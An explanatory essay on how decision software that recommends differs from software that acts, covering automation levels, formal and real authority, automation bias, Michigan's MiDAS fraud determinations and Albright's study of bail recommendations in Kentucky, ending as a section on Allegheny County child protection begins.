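# Recommending Systems and Acting Systems: How the Two Differ and How Recommendations Shape Decisions

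## What it means for a system to recommend or to act

Courts, benefit agencies, hospitals, employers and insurers use software in decisions about individuals. Some software produces advice, such as a risk score for a judge or a shortlist for a recruiter. Other software carries out the decision, for example by stopping a payment or closing an account. A *recommending system* is one whose output has no effect on a case until another actor takes a further step. An *acting system* is one whose output itself changes institutional or material state, such as a payment, a legal status, an account or a file.

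Institutions rely on this distinction because they treat a person's final say as protection against a machine's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, cautions in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful outcomes. The protection a person provides depends on how much the recommendation has already shaped the decision, an empirical question whose answer varies from one office to the next.

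### The do-nothing test

A system acts if its output changes what happens to a case even when nobody does anything afterwards. Suppose the official never opens the file, the supervisor is on leave and the person concerned does not reply. If the case ends up where it would have been had the software never run, the system only recommends.

Inaction often has consequences, so the outcome has to be compared with what would have happened if the software had never run. Someone under arrest stays in jail until a judge sets the terms of release. If a tool recommends detention and the judge never rules, the person remains in jail, but would have remained there without the recommendation.

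Most outputs are easy to classify this way, and the borderline forms become clearer.

A score is a recommendation as long as only people use it. A credit score that nobody looks up does not change what happens to a loan application. If a lender adds a rule that automatically rejects every application with a score below 600, rejections go out without anyone taking a further step, and the score and the rule together form an acting system. The formula behind the score may be the same with or without the rule. Whether a system recommends or acts therefore depends on the whole arrangement in which an organisation uses the software.

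A system that produces a ranked list is also recommending, because the list changes nothing if no one opens it. But the label is not very informative here. When a recruiter reads only the first twenty of four hundred names, a person has taken a further step, yet the other 380 applicants have lost their chance without anyone considering them.

A draft order awaiting signature is a recommendation, however complete the draft is. Signing it may take only a few seconds, but the order has no force until somebody does. A software agent that asks permission before it runs a command is also making a recommendation.

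A system that carries out an action unless someone vetoes it is acting rather than recommending. The reviewer may see the same screen and reasons as someone reviewing a draft order, and may have just as much power to refuse, but the action goes ahead if the reviewer does nothing. TechDispatch describes live oversight as the window in which an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. That window stays open for a draft order until somebody signs it, but closes by itself for an action subject to veto, however busy the reviewer is.

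### Scales between advice and control

Researchers have also drawn finer scales. The economist Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, orders decision-making into four settings, from the least to the most reliant on algorithms:

- people decide with no information from an algorithm;
- people decide with an algorithm's prediction in front of them;
- people decide with a prediction and an explicit recommendation;
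- a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

A system that gives only a prediction or an explicit recommendation is a recommending system, because its output doesn't affect a case unless someone acts on it. A binding rule is different because it takes effect even if no one does anything further.

Albright's main point is that a prediction differs from a recommendation. A prediction is an estimate, for example that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing a court date. A recommendation adds a judgement about what that chance justifies, which Albright calls a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Many mappings fit the same prediction. With identical software, one county could recommend release for everyone below 20% and its neighbour only for those below 10%, because choosing the cut-off is a decision about values as much as about statistics.

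Studies that find that algorithms do better than judges compare the first of the four settings with the last. As Albright points out, people usually keep the final decision even when an algorithm is present, so this is often the wrong comparison for anyone deciding whether to introduce one.

Decades earlier, engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had described a longer scale, with ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Later writers usually reprint the levels in condensed form. The table below follows that form and adds the do-nothing test.

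| Level | Arrangement | If nobody takes a further step | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person does everything | Nothing changes | Neither |
| 2–4 | The machine lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing changes | Recommending |
| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing changes | Recommending |
| 6 | The machine carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | The action runs | Acting |
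| 7–9 | The machine acts, then informs the person always, on request, or at its own discretion | The action has already run | Acting |
| 10 | The machine performs the whole task without the person | The action has already run | Acting |

The boundary between recommending and acting falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-step scale, which correspond to the draft order and the veto. At level 5 nothing happens if the person stays silent, whereas at level 6 the system goes ahead. The levels divide sharply only in this effect of silence, and on other properties they differ by degree.

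The levels also don't measure how much a machine affects what people decide. A level 4 suggestion can determine the decision when an official has only two minutes to review the file, while an attentive expert with a veto may leave a level 6 system with very little influence. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the original report never set out to provide any.

### Formal and real authority

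Even before software, people could have the last word on a decision without controlling the outcome. In their economic model, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". For example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

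In the model a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent looks into possible projects for her. There are at least three projects, all alike at first sight, and for each party at least one is bad enough that someone with no information would rather do nothing than guess. The agent learns what every project is worth with probability *e*, the principal with probability *E*, and each can raise that probability by spending more effort. The agent then recommends a project. An informed principal picks her own favourite whatever the agent has proposed. An uninformed principal accepts the proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be disastrous. Her expected payoff is

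*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the value of her best project, *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself, and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the agent's favourite serves her interests. The middle term is the rubber stamp. The agent effectively decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases and at no point acquires the right to decide any of them.

Suppose the principal informs herself in 20% of cases and the agent in 90%. The agent then has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. If the principal's caseload grows and she can inform herself in only 10%, the agent's share rises to 81%, while her formal authority is unchanged. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency, lenient rules and the presence of several superiors among the conditions that shift real authority downwards. They mention outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the document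 is finished, when they usually have to accept it.

The principal in this model defers because deferring is her best choice given what she knows, not because she is making a mistake. Better information or more time would change her behaviour, but urging her to be independent would not.

Applying Aghion and Tirole's model to software requires some care, because their agent is a person with private interests who works harder if he expects to get his way, and a scoring program has no such interests. The imbalance of information carries over well enough, since an official has a few minutes per file and the program has processed every record in the database. The parameter *α* has a counterpart in the fit between the target that developers built the software to predict and the goal that the official is supposed to serve. Cost, for example, is a poor proxy for need, so an official who judges need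 by following a tool that predicts cost will repeat the tool's error.

### How a recommendation takes hold

A *default* is the outcome that follows if the person in charge does nothing. An acting system's output sets the default directly. A recommending system officially leaves the default unchanged, but an organisation can design its procedure so that staff must act to depart from a recommendation but not to accept it. For example, a referral might go ahead unless a supervisor cancels it. By the do-nothing test, such a procedure is an acting system, even if the staff handbook describes the software as advisory.

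The *option set* is the set of alternatives that a decision-maker is shown and can choose among in practice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent chooses which of his findings to report, and the principal then picks a project. However carefully she weighs the reported projects, she cannot choose one he left out. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list is in the same position. Nobody has argued against the candidates the recruiter didn't see, so there is no argument to resist, and a reviewer who later checks the decisions will see that each looks reasonable given what was on the screen.

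The *burden of justification* is the need to give reasons, make an effort or risk blame when departing from a recommendation but not when following it. Albright's model of bail judges focuses on blame. In the model, when a released defendant is rearrested, the judge takes all the blame if the tool advised against release, but shares it with whoever designed the recommendation if the tool advised release. This can be tested when judges already have the tool's prediction and a new policy attaches a recommendation to it. If recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, decisions should not change, since the information is the same. If recommendations work by reducing the blame for mistakes, judges should move towards the recommended choice.

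The nearest human operator can also take the blame when a system fails. TechDispatch describes this using researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. An official who expects to be blamed this way gains less from following the machine. Which of the two patterns an office has depends on what happened the last time someone there followed a recommendation and it went wrong.

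People may also defer because they stop checking. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Deferring to a good adviser is often sensible, as the uninformed principal shows, but it becomes bias when people have contrary evidence within reach and do not use it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues showed such a lapse in a classic experiment published in 1999. They gave students a simulated flight task. Some worked from the instruments alone, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission), and they followed its advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it (errors of commission). Students without the aid did better at monitoring. The students were novices in a simulator, so the effect may differ in size for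 a caseworker with fifteen years in the job.

Industrial engineers had seen the conditions for the problem earlier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process may increase the difficulties with the human operator rather than remove them, because the classic approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Both works concern people who supervise a machine that is already acting. A judge with a score sheet has plenty to do, so the boredom of the control room is a weak guide to the judge's situation. Time pressure and the adviser's better information, the conditions in Aghion and Tirole's model, seem more relevant to the judge.

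There is evidence that people do not always obey machines. Albright cites four studies in which decision-makers frequently overruled algorithmic recommendations, and ethnographic work on how people's actual use of algorithms differs from what designers expect. She also cites research in which decision-makers' responses to an algorithm varied with the age or socioeconomic status of the person whose case they were deciding.

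### Agreement and influence

Institutions that want to show how a tool is working often report an *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the tool's recommendations. An *override* is a decision that differs from the recommendation. Neither the agreement rate nor the number of overrides measures *influence*, which is the difference between the decisions people make with the recommendations and those they would have made without them.

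Suppose that staff working alone would match the system in 88 of 100 cases, and that they match it in 94 when they can see its recommendation. The recommendation has produced a net change of 6 cases. In most or all of the other 88 matches, staff would have made the same decision without it, so the 94% agreement rate does not by itself show that they approve whatever the system recommends.

The figure of 6 is a minimum. If each case has only two possible outcomes, a net shift of 6 could mean that 6 decisions moved towards the system's recommendation and none moved away. It could also mean that 12 moved towards it and 6 moved away, so that the recommendation changed 18 decisions. Decisions can move away when an official who distrusts the system looks harder at a case because of its recommendation, and rejects an outcome she would otherwise have approved.

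A system can therefore have almost no influence on staff who usually agree with it, and a lot on staff who often override it. Suppose staff would make the same decision as the system in 40 cases out of 100 without its advice, and in 60 with it. They override it 40% of the time, but its advice has changed at least 20 decisions. A count of overrides shows that people can depart from the system, but not how many wanted to and did not.

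To measure a recommendation's influence, researchers need to estimate what people would have decided without it. Nobody can decide the same case twice with a fresh mind, so researchers compare groups of cases that are as similar as possible except for whether a recommendation was present. Albright found such groups in Kentucky's bail courts, where lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Most published figures on human review lack such a comparison, and Michigan's unemployment-fraud cases show what goes wrong when readers try to supply their own.

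### MiDAS, which decided some cases alone

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, processed claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency began developing the software with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to settle as much of the claims process as possible. MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and reopened cases as old as 2007. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan said the system was meant to search for discrepancies in claimants' records, determine automatically whether the claimants had committed fraud, and collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

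An earlier opinion from the Eastern District of Michigan described the sequence. MiDAS raised a flag and generated a questionnaire for the claimant. A set of logic trees, which are chains of fixed if-then rules, then produced a determination. A notice of fraud followed, and then automated collection. The court remarked that the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", but a system does not need advanced AI to meet the definition of an acting system.

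The state would garnish a claimant's wages even if the claimant had moved house and never responded, and no agency employee had acted. The Sixth Circuit noted that failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding, as did certain multiple-choice answers. A complaint reported by Courthouse News put the deadline at 10 days and alleged that no employee reviewed the result. It also alleged that the form had no option for claimants who believed they were entitled to their benefits and had reported honestly, so they had to write this in under "other". If that is right, claimants faced few options as well as a harsh default.

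Other cases had some human involvement. Staff could perform any stage of the process except generating the questionnaire. The word "batch" in the record marked a stage that MiDAS had changed by itself. The agency stopped the fully automatic determinations in August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a court agreement that made the change binding.

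The state then reviewed the old findings, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two groups. The agency reversed the fraud findings in 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved on its own, and in 44% of the 22,589 cases the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. That comes to roughly 44,100 reversals, in line with the total in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives an earlier figure of 93%, based on a first check of only some of the flagged cases.

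It is tempting to subtract 44 from 85 and credit human review with the difference. The figures cannot support this, for several reasons.

The agency did not split similar cases between the computer and its investigators. The second group consists of cases referred for "further review or action", and these may have differed from the start in complexity or strength of evidence. "Involvement" is also a loose description, because staff could handle one stage and leave the others to the software. In some of these cases, a person may have helped open the file but played no part in the finding of fraud.

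The review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. If an investigator found a flag baseless and dropped the case, it would not be among the 22,589. The count therefore leaves out the overrides, which are the best evidence of what the investigators contributed, and can't be used to calculate an agreement rate. The agency also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

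A reversal does not necessarily mean that whoever made the original finding made an error. For most reversals in the final review, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. According to an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had by then reviewed 14,454 cases and reversed 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaging a claimant's wages over a quarter, which could make it look as if someone had worked in weeks when they had not. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Another 15% of the reversals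 were based on information that the agency obtained only during the review. An investigator who correctly applied the agency's own method in 2014 could therefore have had the finding reversed by 2017.

Most importantly, both groups began with a flag from the computer. The investigators never worked through comparable claims without one, so there is no record of what they would have found. The 44% is equally consistent with investigators deferring to the flag and with investigators checking every file but applying a bad rule about quarterly wages.

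## How recommendations changed bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky's bail courts already had access to a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation to most of those predictions without changing the scoring formula. Albright used this change to estimate how much a recommendation alters decisions when the underlying prediction stays the same, a comparison that was missing from Michigan's fraud cases.

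### The risk score and the 2011 law

Kentucky judges usually made bail decisions by phone. After an arrest, a pretrial services officer employed by the courts interviewed the defendant and calculated a risk score. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge.

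The judge could demand *money bail*, a sum the defendant had to post to leave jail, or allow release without it. Albright calls the second option lenient bail. The difference matters most to people who can't pay. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a later case in Fayette County in which a man spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not post $7,500.

The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. Prior misdemeanour convictions and the lack of a verified local address each added two, and prior felony convictions added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told judges the level but not the score, so judges could not tell a 6 from a 13, even though a single point between 13 and 14 changed the label.

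House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade in which Kentucky's incarcerated population grew significantly. The legislature recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. The bill also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers and judges could previously leave out of their discussions.

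Judges could still require money bail from any defendant. According to Albright, a judge who wanted to override the recommendation only had to give the pretrial officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The recommended policy was nevertheless far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases before the law. Albright calculates that a cut-off score of 4 would have kept leniency at its existing level. The legislature set the cut-off at 14, which the scoring formula did not require.

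### Albright's two comparisons

Albright studied first bail decisions by district judges between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, when the state did not change the scoring formula. The sample contains more than 130,000 cases. The bill ran to about 150 pages, and its other changes complicated the study. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so the mix of people coming before a judge might have changed at the same time as the recommendations. Albright therefore removed those offences from the sample.

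Her broader comparison is a *difference-in-differences*, which uses a group unaffected by a policy to estimate what would have happened to the affected group without the policy. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got a new recommendation in June 2011, but high-risk defendants did not. If judges had become more lenient that summer for an unrelated reason, they should have become more lenient toward high-risk defendants too, and subtracting the change for high-risk defendants from the change for the others would remove that effect.

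Leniency hardly changed for high-risk defendants. For other defendants, the rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 50%, from a starting rate of 31%. The method assumes that leniency followed parallel trends in the two groups beforehand. It appears to have done so, although Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check this.

The rise occurred at every score from 0 to 13 and ranged from 10 to 20 percentage points. It was larger relative to the starting rate near the cut-off, because judges had already been harsher there. At a score of 0, the rate rose 14.8 points from a base of 60%, and at a score of 13, it rose 10.1 points from a base of 18%.

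The narrower comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off of 14 points. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after the law only the one with 13 was recommended for lenient bail. In that period, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it.

The recommendation doesn't account for the whole jump. At the same cut-off, the label also switches from moderate to high, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rises from around 40% to 60%. Both differences already existed before June 2011, when there was no recommendation, and the jump was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old jump from the new one, a method economists call *difference-in-discontinuities*, leaves 6.2 points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about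 40%.

### Correcting for judges who had not used the score

The estimates of 50% and 40% are upper bounds because the law changed two things at once for some judges. If an officer had not been mentioning the risk level in phone calls before June 2011, the judge began to hear a prediction and a recommendation at the same time. The raw figures therefore include the effect of the prediction as well as that of the recommendation.

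Court records do not show what officers and judges discussed, so Albright had to estimate how often they had used the risk level before the law. She looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the score goes from 5 to 6. Crossing it changes the label but not the recommendation, because scores of 5 and 6 both had no recommendation before the law and had the same one afterwards. Any jump in judges' decisions at this boundary therefore almost entirely reflects their response to the label.

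| Boundary | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If judges had always used the label, the jump between low and moderate would have been equally large in both periods. The earlier jump was 80% of the later one (7.9/9.9), so Albright infers that judges had been using the label in about 80% of cases. She has to assume that judges who had not been using the label would react to it as those who had, and that its use was equally common at both boundaries.

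She then applies the 80% to the cut-off at 14. Call the effect of the recommendation *R*, the effect of a moderate rather than a high label *L*, and the effect of the difference in felony records *F*. In percentage points,

after the law: *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7

before the law: 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

*R* + 0.2*L* = 6.2.

The unknowns outnumber the equations, but their possible values are limited. A high-risk label and a felony record should make judges stricter if they do anything, so neither *L* nor *F* should be negative. If *F* is zero, *L* reaches its maximum of 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, and *R* is 4.6. If *L* is zero, *R* is the full 6.2. Relative to the base of 16%, the recommendation raised lenient bail by 29% to 39%, which Albright rounds to 30–40%.

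The 30–40% range accounts only for uncertainty about the label, not for error in the measured jumps. The earlier jump at the cut-off is a noisy estimate from less than three months of cases, so the real margin of error is wider.

Albright's other check doesn't require estimating how often judges had heard the label. She looked at defendants with a misdemeanour charge, a score of 0, and no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, who make up 7% of cases. Judges could see without a label that these defendants were low-risk, so the law gave judges practically no new information about them. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This may be the paper's most persuasive result, because if the law had worked only by improving judges' predictions, the effect here should have been close to zero.

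Albright has revised the headline figure. An earlier version, Albright (2023), reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, and McKay's article, which draws on a September 2024 draft, also gives 50% for defendants just below the cut-off. The April 2025 paper gives 30–40%. The abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, also gives 30–40% but describes a change in the cost of certain decisions and no longer mentions liability. In a curriculum vitae dated December 2025, Albright (2025) listed the paper as "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, meaning the journal had asked for changes and had not yet accepted it.

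The 2023 version also reported that judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that this widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The April 2025 paper does not include that analysis.

### Changing a decision without changing a belief

When a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but nobody finds out if a judge jails someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. In Albright's model, this is why it matters that a judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame. In Kentucky, the judge can share it with the legislature.

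Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to detaining a defendant and a loss of *c* to releasing someone who then commits misconduct. If the chance of misconduct is *p*, release has an expected loss of *c* × *p*, so the judge prefers it when *p* is below 1/*c*. With *c* = 4, the threshold is 0.25. The judge would detain a defendant with a 30% chance of misconduct, because release has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for detention.

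When the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame, which lowers *c* to 2.5 and raises the threshold to 0.40. The expected penalty for releasing the same defendant is now 0.75, so the judge releases him, although the judge's estimate of his chance of misconduct is still 30%.

A third of the plainly low-risk defendants did not get lenient bail before the law. A judge with a threshold of 0.25 would have released them, so some judges must have been far more cautious. A judge with *c* = 25 has a threshold of 0.04 and keeps a defendant with a 5% chance of misconduct in jail. If the recommendation lowers *c* to 15, the threshold rises to about 0.07 and the judge releases the defendant. Such changes can explain the 15-point rise for low-risk defendants. If judges vary a lot in how much they fear blame, we would expect a rise at every score.

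Albright offers two anecdotes in support. After New York State changed its bail law, judges in New York City routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, critics called for a district attorney's removal over a low bail for a man who later killed, and they complained in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Neither anecdote comes from Kentucky, and people who cite a rule in public may have had other reasons for following it.

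McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the downside of overriding a recommendation differently. In their model, the recommendation becomes a *reference point*, the result against which people measure gains and losses. A mistake hurts more if the person made it by going against the recommendation than if they made it by following the recommendation.

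Let *w* be the cost of wrongly jailing someone who would have behaved, and *m* the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. Without a recommendation, the judge releases if the chance of misconduct is no higher than

*w* / (*w* + *m*).

Suppose the tool recommends release, and let *k* be the extra cost of wrongly jailing someone against that advice. The threshold becomes

(*w* + *k*) / (*w* + *m* + *k*),

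which is higher. If the tool recommends jail, the extra cost falls on a release that goes wrong, and the threshold drops to *w* / (*w* + *m* + *k*).

With *w* = 1 and *m* = 3, the judge starts from a threshold of 0.25, as before. Setting *k* = 1 for a release recommendation raises the threshold to 2/5, or 0.40, the same shift that Albright's explanation produced.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why *k* might exist. One is institutional. Going against advice can trigger an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor accused of malpractice is safer if she followed standard practice. The other comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which losses weigh more than equal gains. If a judge weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, *k* equals 1 in the example. The same judge, advised to jail a defendant, would lower her threshold from 0.25 to about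 0.14.

The institutional reason fits Kentucky poorly. Because the law recommended release, it should have increased the consequences for judges of wrongly detaining someone. But McLaughlin and Spiess observe that judges may face no scrutiny for this mistake, since nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. The institutional reason fits better where a tool recommends detention and a judge who ignores it is open to criticism, as in the Milwaukee case. The psychological reason could still apply in Kentucky, because a judge can dislike making a mistake even if nobody else will discover it.

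They also consider the burden of justifying a departure, such as having to write a memo, which applies whether or not the departure turns out to be a mistake. If the burden of departing from a release recommendation is *d*, the threshold becomes (*w* + *d*) / (*w* + *m*), and *d* = 0.6 again gives 0.40. But *d* would then have to be 60% of the weight given to wrongly jailing a person, which is a lot when departing takes only two words on the phone. Effort alone is therefore an unlikely explanation of Albright's result.

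Her data can't show which of these explanations is right, because they could each produce the same shift. But the data are evidence against the idea that recommendations work only by improving predictions.

Neither model covers the possibility that some judges followed the recommendation because it was in a statute. They may have thought that judges should respect the legislature's view of how much risk the state should accept, regardless of who would be blamed. These judges too would have changed their decisions without changing their beliefs about the defendant. The recommendation's source matters outside Kentucky, because a software company's recommendation lacks a statute's authority and gives a judge much less protection from blame.

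Elections could help separate these explanations. Kentucky elects its district judges, and Albright lists losing an election among the consequences a judge may face after a release that goes wrong. If fear of blame drives the effect, it should be strongest among judges who are soon up for election, whereas the election date should matter less if the cause is respect for the legislature. Albright's paper does not compare judges by election date.

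### What happened later, and in other courts

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson had studied the same Kentucky law earlier, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges markedly changed how they set bail, but the number of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The change wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Stevenson evaluated the whole law, whereas Albright isolated one part of it. They also emphasise different outcomes. Albright measures whether the judge demanded money, but many defendants who face money bail pay it and leave jail. A recommendation can therefore have a large influence on decisions and a much smaller one on what happens to defendants. For example, if judges give lenient bail to 15 more defendants in every 100, but 10 of those would have paid money bail, only 5 more people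 are out of jail.

The fading of the effect is a more serious qualification. Albright's main figures are averages over the two years after the law, so they overstate the effect remaining at the end of that period if it was shrinking. A decline could fit any of the explanations above. Judges might have learned that the public blamed them for a bad release whatever the legislature had recommended, or that nobody minded when they departed from the recommendation. The two studies don't show whether either of these happened.

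*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that found even less influence. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a tool Kentucky adopted in July 2013, in a random selection of cases and decided the others without it. In the preliminary data, the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Random selection removes the concern that something else changed at the same time, which Albright has to address by argument and adjustment.

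But the trial compared decisions made with and without a tool, whereas the Kentucky judges had a prediction in both periods. A small average change may also hide changes in opposite directions. McLaughlin and Spiess summarise the trial as finding more lenient decisions for women and much stricter ones for men the algorithm rated as risky. Imai and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive.

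The Dane County result is more typical than Albright's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on AI tools in pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that the effect on decisions is modest or non-existent. They also found large gaps in the evidence, including on how judges' individual characteristics affect their response to advice.

Kentucky may stand out partly because the recommendations differed so much from existing practice. The legislature recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases to judges who had been granting it in 32%, so the recommendations could change many decisions. A small effect in a court where the tool mostly agrees with the judges doesn't show how the same judges would respond to advice they disliked.

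Judges can also ignore a tool. In an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a researcher who interviewed judges about a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania reports that they disregarded it, most often because they did not find it helpful. Activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission, after years of public hearings, to remove the most controversial features, including the direct display of risk scores to judges, so the tool gave judges little to follow or depart from.

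There is evidence that recommendations influenced courts long before they came from software. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) studied cases in which someone had made an arithmetic mistake when calculating the sentence the guidelines recommended. As Albright describes the results, mistakenly high or low recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed. This evidence is unusually clean because an arithmetic mistake contains no information about the defendant.

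A study of US immigration detention also suggests that recommendations affect decisions, though the evidence is less clear. David Hausman found that release rates at Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk assessment. Albright notes that the agency's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed solely to the removal of the recommendations.

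### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

If recommendations make judges override less often, it matters whether the lost overrides would have improved decisions. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and a judge who is afraid to depart from the recommendation makes less use of it. In the model, this fear never improves decisions and can make them worse than if the judge had received no recommendation.

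In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied real overrides of bail recommendations in another court system. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to dramatic events. Albright cites another finding from the study, that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of blame would produce this pattern.

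For most judges in that study, fewer overrides would not have reduced accuracy and might have improved it. Accuracy would have fallen only for the few judges whose overrides were good. Pressure to conform affects everyone in the court, so a county that wants to keep the good overrides would first have to find out which judges make them. Counting overrides does little to identify these judges, because a judge with sound private information and a judge who overreacts to the news may depart from the algorithm equally often.

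The pessimistic result also depends on the judge and the tool's designer agreeing about how bad each kind of mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that when the judge and designer disagree, the recommendation's influence may improve decisions from the designer's point of view. Kentucky was clearly such a case, because its legislature thought judges demanded money too often. The recommendation brought the judges' decisions closer to the legislature's policy. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the legislature or the judges had the better view of how much risk to accept, which tests of predictive accuracy cannot determine.

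McLaughlin and Spiess show that even when the judge and designer agree, the best recommendation often differs from the decision the algorithm would make on its own. In one example, the judge and the machine each receive a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant will commit misconduct if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the two kinds of error are weighted as above, a machine deciding alone would release only when its number was 0.25 or less. If the machine instead advises a judge who isn't unduly swayed by it, the best cut-off is 0.5, because an even split of the cases gives the judge the most information and she can apply the needed caution when she decides.

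If the judge is too reluctant to overrule a recommendation to jail, the cut-off should move above 0.5 so that she receives this recommendation less often. Another remedy is to add a third answer, "don't know", for cases in the middle. This gives the judge more detail than a yes or no, and leaves her free to use her own information where the machine's prediction is least certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, as long as a "don't know" carries no extra penalty for the judge, some set of recommendations that includes it will do at least as well as either the judge or the machine deciding alone. When judges see a full risk score, they may read a recommendation into it, and withholding the middle scores can then improve decisions even though it removes information.

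Kentucky's law also gave some defendants a risk label but no recommendation, in this case those labeled high-risk. Judges kept granting them lenient bail at almost the same rate as before.

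## A default that staff could override in Allegheny County child protection

A Kentucky judge could depart from the legislature's recommendation with a couple of words of explanation over the phone. Departing from a recommendation is harder for staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a family one of its highest scores, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score, so researchers could later check whether staff followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

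### How the tool scores a call

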